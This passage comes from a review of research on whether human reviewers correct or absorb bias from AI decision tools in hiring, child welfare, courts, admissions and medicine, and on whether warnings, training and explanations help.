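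The students probably differed widely in how much the AI misled them. The standard deviation in the assisted group was 3.17 errors, larger than the average, which suggests that some students copied most of the AI's mistakes and many copied few or none. Those who thought the AI more accurate made more errors. Trust may have made them careless, but students who missed the AI's mistakes would also have had good reason to think it accurate.

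The other two experiments also had people work without the AI after using it. In one, 199 people classified 60 images, about half of the people with the AI's help and the rest without it, and then everyone classified 25 more alone. In the other, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others starting alone. Vicente and Matute report that people who moved from working with the AI to working alone made the same errors the AI had made.

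The participants seem to have learned from the AI how to classify that kind of image, even though its advice contradicted their instructions. They can't have been deferring to the AI, because it was no longer advising them. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, used the same kind of test to examine warnings.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how long a bias lasts in practice. The unaided stage came straight after the assisted one and contained at most 40 images, so it can't show what would remain after a week. The disease was also invented, and participants had no earlier experience to rely on. A radiologist who had read thousands of scans before using an AI might be harder to mislead.

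The AI's errors also involved a type of image and didn't disadvantage any group of people. A recruiter could learn to undervalue applicants from one group in a similar way, but recruiters have beliefs about social groups that students don't have about coloured cells. Those beliefs might make recruiters resist the AI's bias or adopt it faster.

### Learning a bias from repeated advice

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined how a small human bias can grow as it passes through an AI system and back to people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

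The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It then classified 65% of new groups as sad. When they trained the same model on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias, so the model's design didn't cause the bias.

The bias grew because the human judgements were inconsistent. If people's answers were random except that 53% of them were "sad", a model could best predict them by answering "sad" every time, which would be right 53% of the time. The model did this when the researchers trained it on labels like these. When they trained it on correct labels with the same small bias towards "sad", the bias stayed at 3%. Past hiring decisions are often inconsistent too, so a slight preference in an employer's records might become a stronger one in its software.

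A new set of participants first judged faces alone for 150 rounds and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did another 300 rounds with the biased model. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the model disagreed.

More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the model's also changed. They chose "sad" in 50.7% of these first answers during the first block of rounds with the model, and in 61.4% during the last block. Requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's therefore didn't keep their judgement independent for long.

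Glickman and Sharot found no such growth in bias when people took the model's place in the chain. Participants also learned less of the bias when the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's. People may have picked up the bias both because the model was more consistent than a human and because they expected an AI to be good at the task. Trusting an AI can be reasonable, since the researchers also found that an accurate one improved people's judgement.

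The last participants were still working alongside the model, so this experiment shows that people learned a bias but doesn't show whether it lasted. Judging the mood of a set of faces is also very different from making a decision about a person's job. Glickman and Sharot's series involved 1,401 people, and they report that participants also became more biased in several other tasks, including one with a widely used system that generates images from text.

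### Which recommendations people correct

People who often correct an AI may still correct the wrong recommendations. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in an online experiment to choose between an algorithm's prediction and another participant's. The two were equally accurate, but people chose the algorithm's 66% of the time. Some participants had to accept the prediction as it was, and others could monitor and adjust it.

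Participants who could adjust recommendations were less likely to do so when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Overall, letting people make adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

A regulator who counted how often reviewers override an AI would learn little about whether their review worked. For example, a reviewer might receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are badly wrong, and change 20% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Her 19 changes might look like diligent oversight, but only one of them dealt with a serious error.

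Participants were also 7 percentage points more likely to prefer the algorithm if they could adjust its predictions. This gives some support to Green's claim that the promise of human review makes people more willing to accept an algorithm. But choosing a source of predictions in an online experiment is much less serious than approving software for a court. The experiment also measured accuracy, not discrimination. Reviewers who miss the largest errors might also miss biased ones, but that would need a separate test.

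### Lay people and professionals

The table compares how often people followed the AI in the four experiments that allow an estimate. Glickman and Sharot measured the 33% directly. The other figures are rough calculations from the published results.

| Experiment | Participants | Basis for their own judgement | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | Mostly lay people | Equally qualified candidates | 67–81% of cases |
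| Glickman and Sharot, first experiment | Lay people | Half-second view of faces | 33% of disagreements |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | Psychology students | A clear rule and visible evidence | 16% of misleading cases |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, strongest advice | HR and banking professionals | Applicants with different profiles | 10% of cases |

The results may differ because people rely on an AI when they have little else to go on. Wilson's participants had almost no other basis for choosing, while the students had a clear rule and the professionals had firm preferences. Those preferences helped the professionals resist the AI's influence but didn't help them choose good applicants. It's also possible that professionals resist AI advice better than lay people, but the evidence for this is weak because the students also resisted it most of the time and the tasks differed in many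 other ways.

An employer's best response depends on which explanation is right. If expertise protects people, the employer can reduce the risk by assigning review to experienced staff. If people follow an AI because applicants are closely matched, experienced staff will follow it in those cases too, and the employer would do better to correct the software or give reviewers more information.

The experiments show fairly convincingly that biased advice can change lay people's decisions. They also show that people can keep making an AI's errors for a short time after the AI is removed, at least in a simple visual task.

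The evidence on professionals is thinner. The Joint Research Centre's large study shows that a discriminatory AI can shift their choices, though only modestly, but its participants weren't doing their normal work. They had to choose people for their speed at adding numbers, which recruiters don't usually do, and some participants objected that the profiles left out information they would want. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, which suggests that expertise may not be a dependable safeguard.

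None of the persistence experiments tested professionals on their own kind of work. Professionals could be more or less susceptible to lasting bias than the people tested. A few wrong recommendations may not change what an experienced doctor already knows. But she may also use the same system thousands of times, and Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed more of the bias the longer they worked with the model.

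### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine features that existing experiments have only separately. Professionals, such as recruiters, would assess realistic applications for jobs they normally fill. The researchers would randomly assign them to work with no AI, a fair AI or a biased one. All three groups would assess the same applicants, so any consistent difference between the groups' decisions would have to come from the AI.

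The applicants should include some pairs who are nearly equal and others who clearly differ in quality. In some of the unequal pairs, the biased AI would recommend the weaker candidate. Recruiters who followed it only when candidates were nearly equal would be using it to break ties. If they also followed it when it recommended a clearly weaker candidate, the problem would be more serious, and human review would offer little protection.

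After several weeks, the researchers would remove the AI and keep measuring for several more. The main comparison would be the group that had used the fair AI, because working with any AI might change how people decide. If the bias disappeared once the AI was removed, an employer could solve the problem by withdrawing or correcting the AI. If the recruiters who had used the biased AI still selected fewer people from the disadvantaged group a month later, the employer would also have to address the recruiters' own judgement.

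The experiment would need to be large, because any lasting effect would probably be smaller than the immediate one. Suppose the researchers measure how often recruiters choose the candidate from group B when the other candidate is from group A. The number of decisions needed in each group of recruiters is roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual share of choices that go to group B, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Using 7.84 gives them an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p is 50%, they need about 1,570 decisions per group to detect a five-percentage-point difference and 9,800 to detect a two-point difference. Two hundred recruiters making 50 decisions each would provide 10,000, though the researchers would need more if each recruiter's decisions tended to be similar.

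Researchers couldn't ethically give biased advice to people deciding about real applicants, so they would have to use invented applications, or old ones whose outcomes could no longer change. Recruiters in such an experiment might take less care than they would at work, or more care if they guessed its purpose. Researchers would need records of real decisions to find out which.

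## Do professionals correct AI bias in real workplaces?

Researchers have studied the real decisions of recruiters, child-welfare workers, judges and admissions officers who could see an AI score or recommendation. These professionals went against the AI much more often than the volunteers in the résumé experiment. In Danish recruiting and in child welfare in Pennsylvania, their decisions were less skewed than the software's choices would have been. But in Kentucky's courts, judges widened the racial gap when they went against the AI.

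Few of these studies assigned anyone at random to work with or without AI, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs and usually choose about 23 people to contact for each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each way of working, they divided the share of women's CVs that were selected by the share of men's, so a ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate.

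| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (its top picks) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

The AI-only figure is hypothetical. It assumes that the software contacted its highest-ranked candidates, as many per job as the recruiter really contacted.

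The combination gave the most balanced lists, beating manual search by 0.041. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, which is the advantage of the later searches alone.) But recruiters decided job by job whether to look at the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed. They appear to have, because the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where recruiters skipped them. That difference of about 0.03 arose before any recruiter chose a candidate and is most of the 0.041. The study is therefore weak evidence that seeing the AI's list makes recruiters fairer.

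Across 37,070 jobs, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters took from its list had a ratio of 0.791. This comparison is better evidence that recruiters correct the list itself, because both ratios come from the same jobs.

How they did this is unclear. Jobindex has hidden names, photos and gender in its search results since 2021, so recruiters could hardly have balanced their lists deliberately. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned a preference for men from the years when recruiters could still see these details. Recruiters who now judge the CVs without names might not share that preference. Recruiters also seemed to do better when they paid closer attention. When they searched without the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.813 for the people they contacted.

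The ratios compare selected candidates with everyone whose CV was online, whether or not they were qualified. If Jobindex had few vacancies in fields where many women work, the ratio would fall below 1 even without bias. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because men also had the advantage within 85% of the 87 job categories. Among electricians, for example, the ratio was 0.59. Nobody knows whom the employers hired.

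### Faulty scores at a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records, including the family's past contact with child welfare, courts and jails. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

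For more than a year, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often a zero where there should have been a history. This created an experiment that no agency could ethically have staged. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones workers saw.

Workers often made the right decision even when the score was wrong. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that the model had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, but for only 15% of the others in that range. Workers also investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled so by mistake.

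The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They heard the call and could open the original records, which still showed the missing history, so they could reach the right answer by judging the family for themselves. This helps protect against faulty data, but it may not help against a biased model, because the workers consult the same records the model learned its bias from.

Workers were also worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families whose risk was overestimated about as often as families with correct scores. A tool biased against Black families will typically err by overestimating their risk, which is the kind of error these workers caught less often.

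### The racial gap in Allegheny County

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if the county had let the model decide, assuming that the county would then have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when workers could see the score but made the decisions themselves.

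The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the corrected data, and the main result held.

| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
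| Model alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Correcting the data reversed one finding. The model alone had made the correct decision more often than the workers by 4.5 points, but in the corrected data it did so less often, by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about whether the model or the workers were more accurate.

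The county never intended to let the model decide alone, so the researchers had to assume a cut-off score, and the size of the model's gap depends on which one they used. They chose 15 because the tool labels scores of 15 and above as high risk and because it would lead to a realistic number of investigations. That cut-off produced the second-largest gap of all those from 10 to 20, but workers had a smaller gap than the model at every cut-off the researchers tried. A gap may also reflect real differences in children's need for protection, which these figures can't separate from bias.

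The team also observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors, who disagreed with the model in both directions for both groups rather than simply sparing Black families and investigating more white ones. GroupLens' blog post of the same name, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes one who checked a parent's criminal record only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term from a decade earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The model counts such a record as a sign of risk. If old records are more common among Black parents, a worker who ignores them will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race.

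A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), examined whether the tool had changed the workers' decisions. It compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

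This fall is larger than the 0.7 points in the corrected data, probably in part because Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports instead of children and used records going back to 2010 instead of 2015. Their result depends on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and they found no sign that it was already closing before 2016. Two of the three researchers also helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

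The improvement came mainly from the highest-scoring reports, which the tool sends for investigation by default. De-Arteaga and colleagues had seen a hint of this earlier, when investigations of such cases rose slightly more for white children than for Black children. Workers may previously have left some high-risk white families uninvestigated. If so, the tool was correcting the workers' bias while the workers kept the tool's own racial gap out of their decisions.

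### A randomised trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. Their paper, *Better Together?*, is separate from the Leuven legal study with the same main title. They randomly split 4,681 children into two groups, keeping households together. Teams of about five social workers saw a risk score for children in one group but not the other.

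Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though chance could still explain the difference (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved (p just under 0.05). The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Their notes suggest that the score, by summarising a family's history, let them focus their discussions on what had changed since. The teams also always had information the model lacked, because the current allegation wasn't one of its inputs.

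The results on race are much less certain. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Differences in later harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but none of those reductions was statistically significant.

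All of these comparisons are with unaided teams. The researchers could not legally let the model decide any family's case, so they could only estimate how it would have performed alone. They concluded that it would probably have done worse than the teams, particularly by sending investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

### Judges and risk scores

The main evidence against relying on professional discretion comes from courts. When judges set bail or a sentence, they use tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* concludes that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on these decisions and that judges often override them.

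Kentucky told its judges to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail unless they had a reason not to. Judges overrode low scores more often for Black defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as a second cause of the wider racial gap in release without money bail.

This second cause can widen a gap even if every judge is even-handed. Suppose one county's judge releases 90% of low-risk defendants and another's releases 60%, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 low-risk white defendants live in the first county and 80 of 100 low-risk Black defendants live in the second, the judges will release 84 of the white defendants and 66 of the Black ones, even though an audit of each judge would find no racial bias.

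*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises two other court studies that found weaker effects. In Virginia, felony defendants with higher scores received longer sentences. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time, and public safety did not improve as expected. In a randomised trial of a bail tool, showing the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. That trial involved only one judge, according to *Better Together?*, so it can't show how judges in general respond.

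Researchers still know little about whether judges' overrides make decisions more accurate, and *Man and machine* lists the question among those that need more research. If a judge jails 20 of 100 defendants whom the tool rated safe, nobody can observe whether those 20 would have offended if released. Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for some overrides. For example, a defendant's youth raises the predicted risk, but a judge may reasonably see it as a reason for leniency.

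Judges seem to catch some errors. In Maryland, human mistakes sometimes made sentencing recommendations too high or too low. According to a study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too severe but went along with lenient mistakes for violent offences. The hotline workers tended to do the opposite, catching scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. Perhaps both groups guard best against the mistake they fear more, which is an unjust sentence for the judges and an abused child for the hotline workers.

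### Scores in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports the strongest test of whether a score sways professionals, conducted at a selective American university. Researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but often disagreed about individuals. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, admissions officers would see. The experiment was ethically acceptable because neither model was known to be worse.

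The models gave 14,305 applicants different scores, about two points apart on average. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no clear effect among first-generation students or under-represented minorities.

The experiment could rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. It admitted about 4.0% of those shown with their lower score and about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score, a ratio of roughly 0.9. If the true effect were at the top of the plausible range, the ratio would be just under 0.8, low enough to fail the four-fifths rule if the two sets of applicants were demographic groups. The experiment therefore rules out strong deference to the score, but not a smaller influence that would matter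 to applicants.

The experiment also can't show why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation. Because the two models differed in arbitrary ways, the experiment didn't test how officers would respond to a score that consistently marked down one group.

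### Unaided people or AI alone

Whether professionals corrected the AI depends on the comparison. In Allegheny County's corrected data, workers with the tool had a gap 10.8 points smaller than the model alone would have produced, which is the relevant comparison for an agency thinking of removing its reviewers. But their gap was only 0.7 points smaller than before they had the tool, and that comparison matters more to an agency deciding whether to buy the software.

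Reviewers can also show a smaller gap than the AI and still have picked up some of its bias. In the earlier hypothetical example, even-handed reviewers usually followed a biased system but narrowed its gap from 20 points to 16. A study that compared them only with the software would credit them with reducing bias, although they would have produced no gap without it.

With all three figures, it is possible to estimate how much of the AI's bias got through. Suppose the Allegheny workers had followed the model in a share *f* of cases and otherwise decided as before. Their gap would have been

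7.8 + *f* × (17.9 − 7.8)

or 12.9 points if they had followed it half the time. The real gap was 7.1, slightly below what even *f* = 0 would give, so there is no sign that the model's extra disparity reached the workers' decisions. Yet they weren't ignoring the tool. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before it arrived and 71% afterwards. They seem to have used its information about individual families without adopting its overall racial pattern.

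The Danish result also falls outside the range between recruiters alone and AI alone, which a simple mixture of the two can't produce. Either the list changed how recruiters searched, or recruiters used it for jobs that would have produced more balanced lists anyway.

### Why workplaces differ from the laboratory

Volunteers in the résumé experiment favoured the AI's preferred group up to about 90% of the time when its advice was severely biased. The best-supported explanation for the difference is that professionals at work usually have independent information, which makes it easier to disagree with software. Hotline workers hear the call, and admissions officers read recommendation letters that the models never used. The résumé volunteers saw only closely matched candidates and the AI's recommendation. In Colorado, too, the benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, where the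 team had more to discuss. But judges in Kentucky also knew things that the tool didn't, and the racial gap still grew, so independent information doesn't guarantee that professionals will depart from the software's advice fairly.

Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers at a child abuse hotline stayed closer to the risk score than senior colleagues who had made decisions before it existed. If that early practice is protective, the protection will fade as agencies hire staff who have never worked without a score. But the senior workers weren't necessarily right to stay further from the score, and they also investigated more families overall. Kaya and Bogers cite a recruiting experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced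 recruiters stopped paying attention.

More time probably helps, though none of these studies varied how much time people had. The résumé volunteers had four minutes for five candidates. Three-quarters of the Colorado discussions took less than 15 minutes, but each involved several people and only one report. Jobindex tells its recruiters to work faster in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender ratio varied from month to month.

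Hiding identities can't explain the general pattern. Jobindex concealed gender, but hotline workers could look up a family's demographic details and still avoided reproducing the model's gap in their decisions. Hiding identities prevents one kind of selective override, because recruiters can't deliberately treat women differently if they can't tell who is a woman. This works less well when a CV contains other clues.

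Nearly all these professionals were free to ignore the tool. That freedom protected Allegheny families from mistaken scores, but it also let Kentucky's judges treat similar defendants differently. In Allegheny, the racial gap fell most among reports where the tool set a default that workers needed approval to override. A default may therefore reduce bias if the people are more biased than the model, but increase it if the model is more biased.

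The workplace results probably look better than they should because of how the cases were selected. Recruiters chose which jobs to use AI for. Allegheny County is unusually willing to open its records to researchers, and agencies with worse results may be less willing. No workplace study involved a system as biased as the worst one in the résumé experiment, which always preferred one group. The laboratory and workplace results may therefore differ partly because the workplace AI was less biased.

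The evidence on long exposure also conflicts. Participants in the experiment with faces absorbed more of the model's bias as they went on, while Virginia's judges relied on their tool less over time. At Jobindex, the lists recruiters made with the AI became more balanced over 27 months. The AI's own recommendations did too, although nobody had retrained it, so the change may have come from the CVs.

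### Randomising the score at work

A study combining the designs of the Colorado trial and the admissions experiment would settle whether professionals correct AI bias in real workplaces. An agency or employer would randomly assign each new case to one of three conditions, in which staff saw no score, a score from one model, or a score from a second model. The two models would be about equally accurate overall, but one would rate a particular group less favourably. An organisation already choosing between two such models could run the trial without giving anyone a score it had reason to think inferior. If it knew that one model treated a group unfairly, it shouldn't use that model on real people.

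The computer would calculate both models' scores for every case, including those where staff saw neither, so the researchers could compare the staff's decisions with those each model would have produced. Comparing the two groups where staff saw scores would show how much the difference between the models affected the staff's decisions. Comparing both with the group where staff saw none would show whether staff were fairer with or without AI. Staff could not choose when to use the tool, and repeat cases would stay in their original group, as they did in Colorado.

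The researchers would also need an outcome that neither the staff nor the model controlled, such as hospital records in child welfare or later job performance in hiring. Without one, they could measure a gap between groups but could not tell whether it was justified. Even with job performance data, they would not learn how well rejected applicants would have done.

Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a change in the gap between two groups means comparing four rates, one for each group in each of two conditions, so each of the four needs about

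n = 4 × 7.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The 7.84 sets the same statistical standard as in the earlier calculation. If staff investigate 44% of reports (p) and the gap changes by 3.3 percentage points (d), as it did in Allegheny, n is about 7,100. Three conditions and two groups would require some 42,600 reports. The Allegheny study drew on about 8,000 reports a year, so that county alone would need more than five years, and longer still because the same families often appear more than once. Several counties would have to run the trial together, using the same models and the same rules about who sees the score.

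## Can training, warnings or a different workflow make review catch bias?

An agency that can't run a multi-county trial still has to decide how its staff should work with the software it buys. The agency could warn staff about errors, train them, give them explanations of the software's advice, change how or when they see that advice, or give them more time. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but usually to see whether people catch mistakes in general, and only a few of the tests involved bias against a group.

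### Warnings

The simplest measure is an on-screen reminder that the AI can be wrong, meant to make operators check its output more carefully. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such messages in three experiments with the fictional disease from their earlier work. The AI again gave the wrong answer for one type of image, which made up ten of the first 60 images. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more images without it.

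The first experiment involved 175 students. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second experiment, half of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

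The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors in the first 60 images (AI on) | Errors in the last 25 images (AI off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
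| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the warnings roughly halved errors in the first two experiments but made no significant difference in the third. The second and third experiments used the same message, so an employer can't count on it to work.

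The warnings probably did reduce the bias that people kept afterwards. In all three experiments, once the AI was off, people who had been warned about errors had error rates 9 to 14 percentage points lower than people who hadn't. The individual experiments give weaker evidence, because the difference between the two groups wasn't significant in the first or the third. Vicente and Matute point out that in the third, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned group still made more than twice as many errors as people who had never used it.

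The last stage also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. Warnings did not significantly change how often people classified these images in the direction of the AI's bias. A warning may therefore help people with cases like those they have already seen without stopping the bias from spreading to new ones.

Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong wasn't enough to keep people from making errors. In the first experiment, the students who read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was the closest guess to the true rate of 17%, but these students made the most errors and seem not to have known when the AI was wrong.

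Recruiters would find that even harder because, unlike the students, they have no clear rule to tell which recommendations are wrong. The Joint Research Centre also warned the professionals in its study about the discriminatory system, but the system's grades influenced them anyway.

Warnings are easy to display, but they can make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias reduced people's trust in a fair model.

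### Bias training

Some employers use implicit association tests to teach staff about unconscious bias. Test takers sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and a computer measures whether they sort some pairings faster than others. Wilson and colleagues used a five-minute version that paired racial groups with high or low social status. They randomly assigned participants to take it before or after screening résumés.

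When people took the test first, they selected about 13% more candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for a job. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often for well-paid jobs, and Asian candidates less often for poorly paid jobs.

This is weak evidence for bias training. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no follow-up comparison between particular conditions was significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so learning about their own bias may not have been what changed those choices. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might work as well. Everyone did both tasks in one session of about 25 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next working day.

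The effect also did not vary significantly with what the AI recommended, so the test seems to have pushed choices in one direction whether or not the AI was biased. This would help if the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, but would add to the bias if it already favoured Black candidates for them. Even if the 13% means percentage points, it is much smaller than the 41-point shift towards White candidates for well-paid jobs that severe AI bias produced.

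Training can also cover the software itself. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. A bank could show recruiters pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's group but received different scores. This would teach them what the bias looks like, but they would rarely see such a pair in their daily work.

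### Explanations

An explanation could help an operator reject advice based on a bad reason. If software marks down an applicant for a gap in her career, a recruiter who sees that reason can decide that the gap doesn't matter.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of AI predictions in 2023 with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the clinicians, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions.

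PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with their unaided work, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3%. The explanations did not make up for the biased predictions, even though they revealed the problem. They highlighted irrelevant information the biased models had used, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour said developers still need to find ways to explain a model's decisions that clinicians can understand.

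Language models can now explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand but may also be more persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent text can convince people to accept wrong answers, and describes the evidence on explanations as conflicting.

The results from radiology are mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons.

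Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, while the other two formats made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But when both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed them 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better or worse at rejecting errors. Some of the improvement may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't.

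The list of five diagnoses was riskier. When its first diagnosis and the reasons given were wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. All these rates are uncertain because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clearer benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, 47.5% of people who saw a language model's explanation recovered from the error, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only the answer. The explanations also made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right.

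The difference may depend on how easily people can check an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. People can check an explanation of a test answer using the question alone, but checking a hiring recommendation takes information that the recommendation doesn't contain. Sources may also help by making answers easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

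A care summary could link each sentence to the passage in the case file that supports it. These links would help a social worker catch an invented illness, but not the omissions Rickman found in women's summaries, because a detail left out of the summary has no link.

None of these language-model experiments tested bias against a group, and even an accurate explanation can hide that kind of bias. Suppose the software marks down a woman because she has only two years of management experience. The recruiter can confirm this from her résumé but can't tell that the software gave a higher score to a man with the same two years.

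Explanations also take time to read. Spitzer's step-by-step versions averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the standard output. At 240 words a minute, the extra reading takes about half a minute per case, or 21 hours for a position with 2,404 applications.

### Instructions and neutral flags

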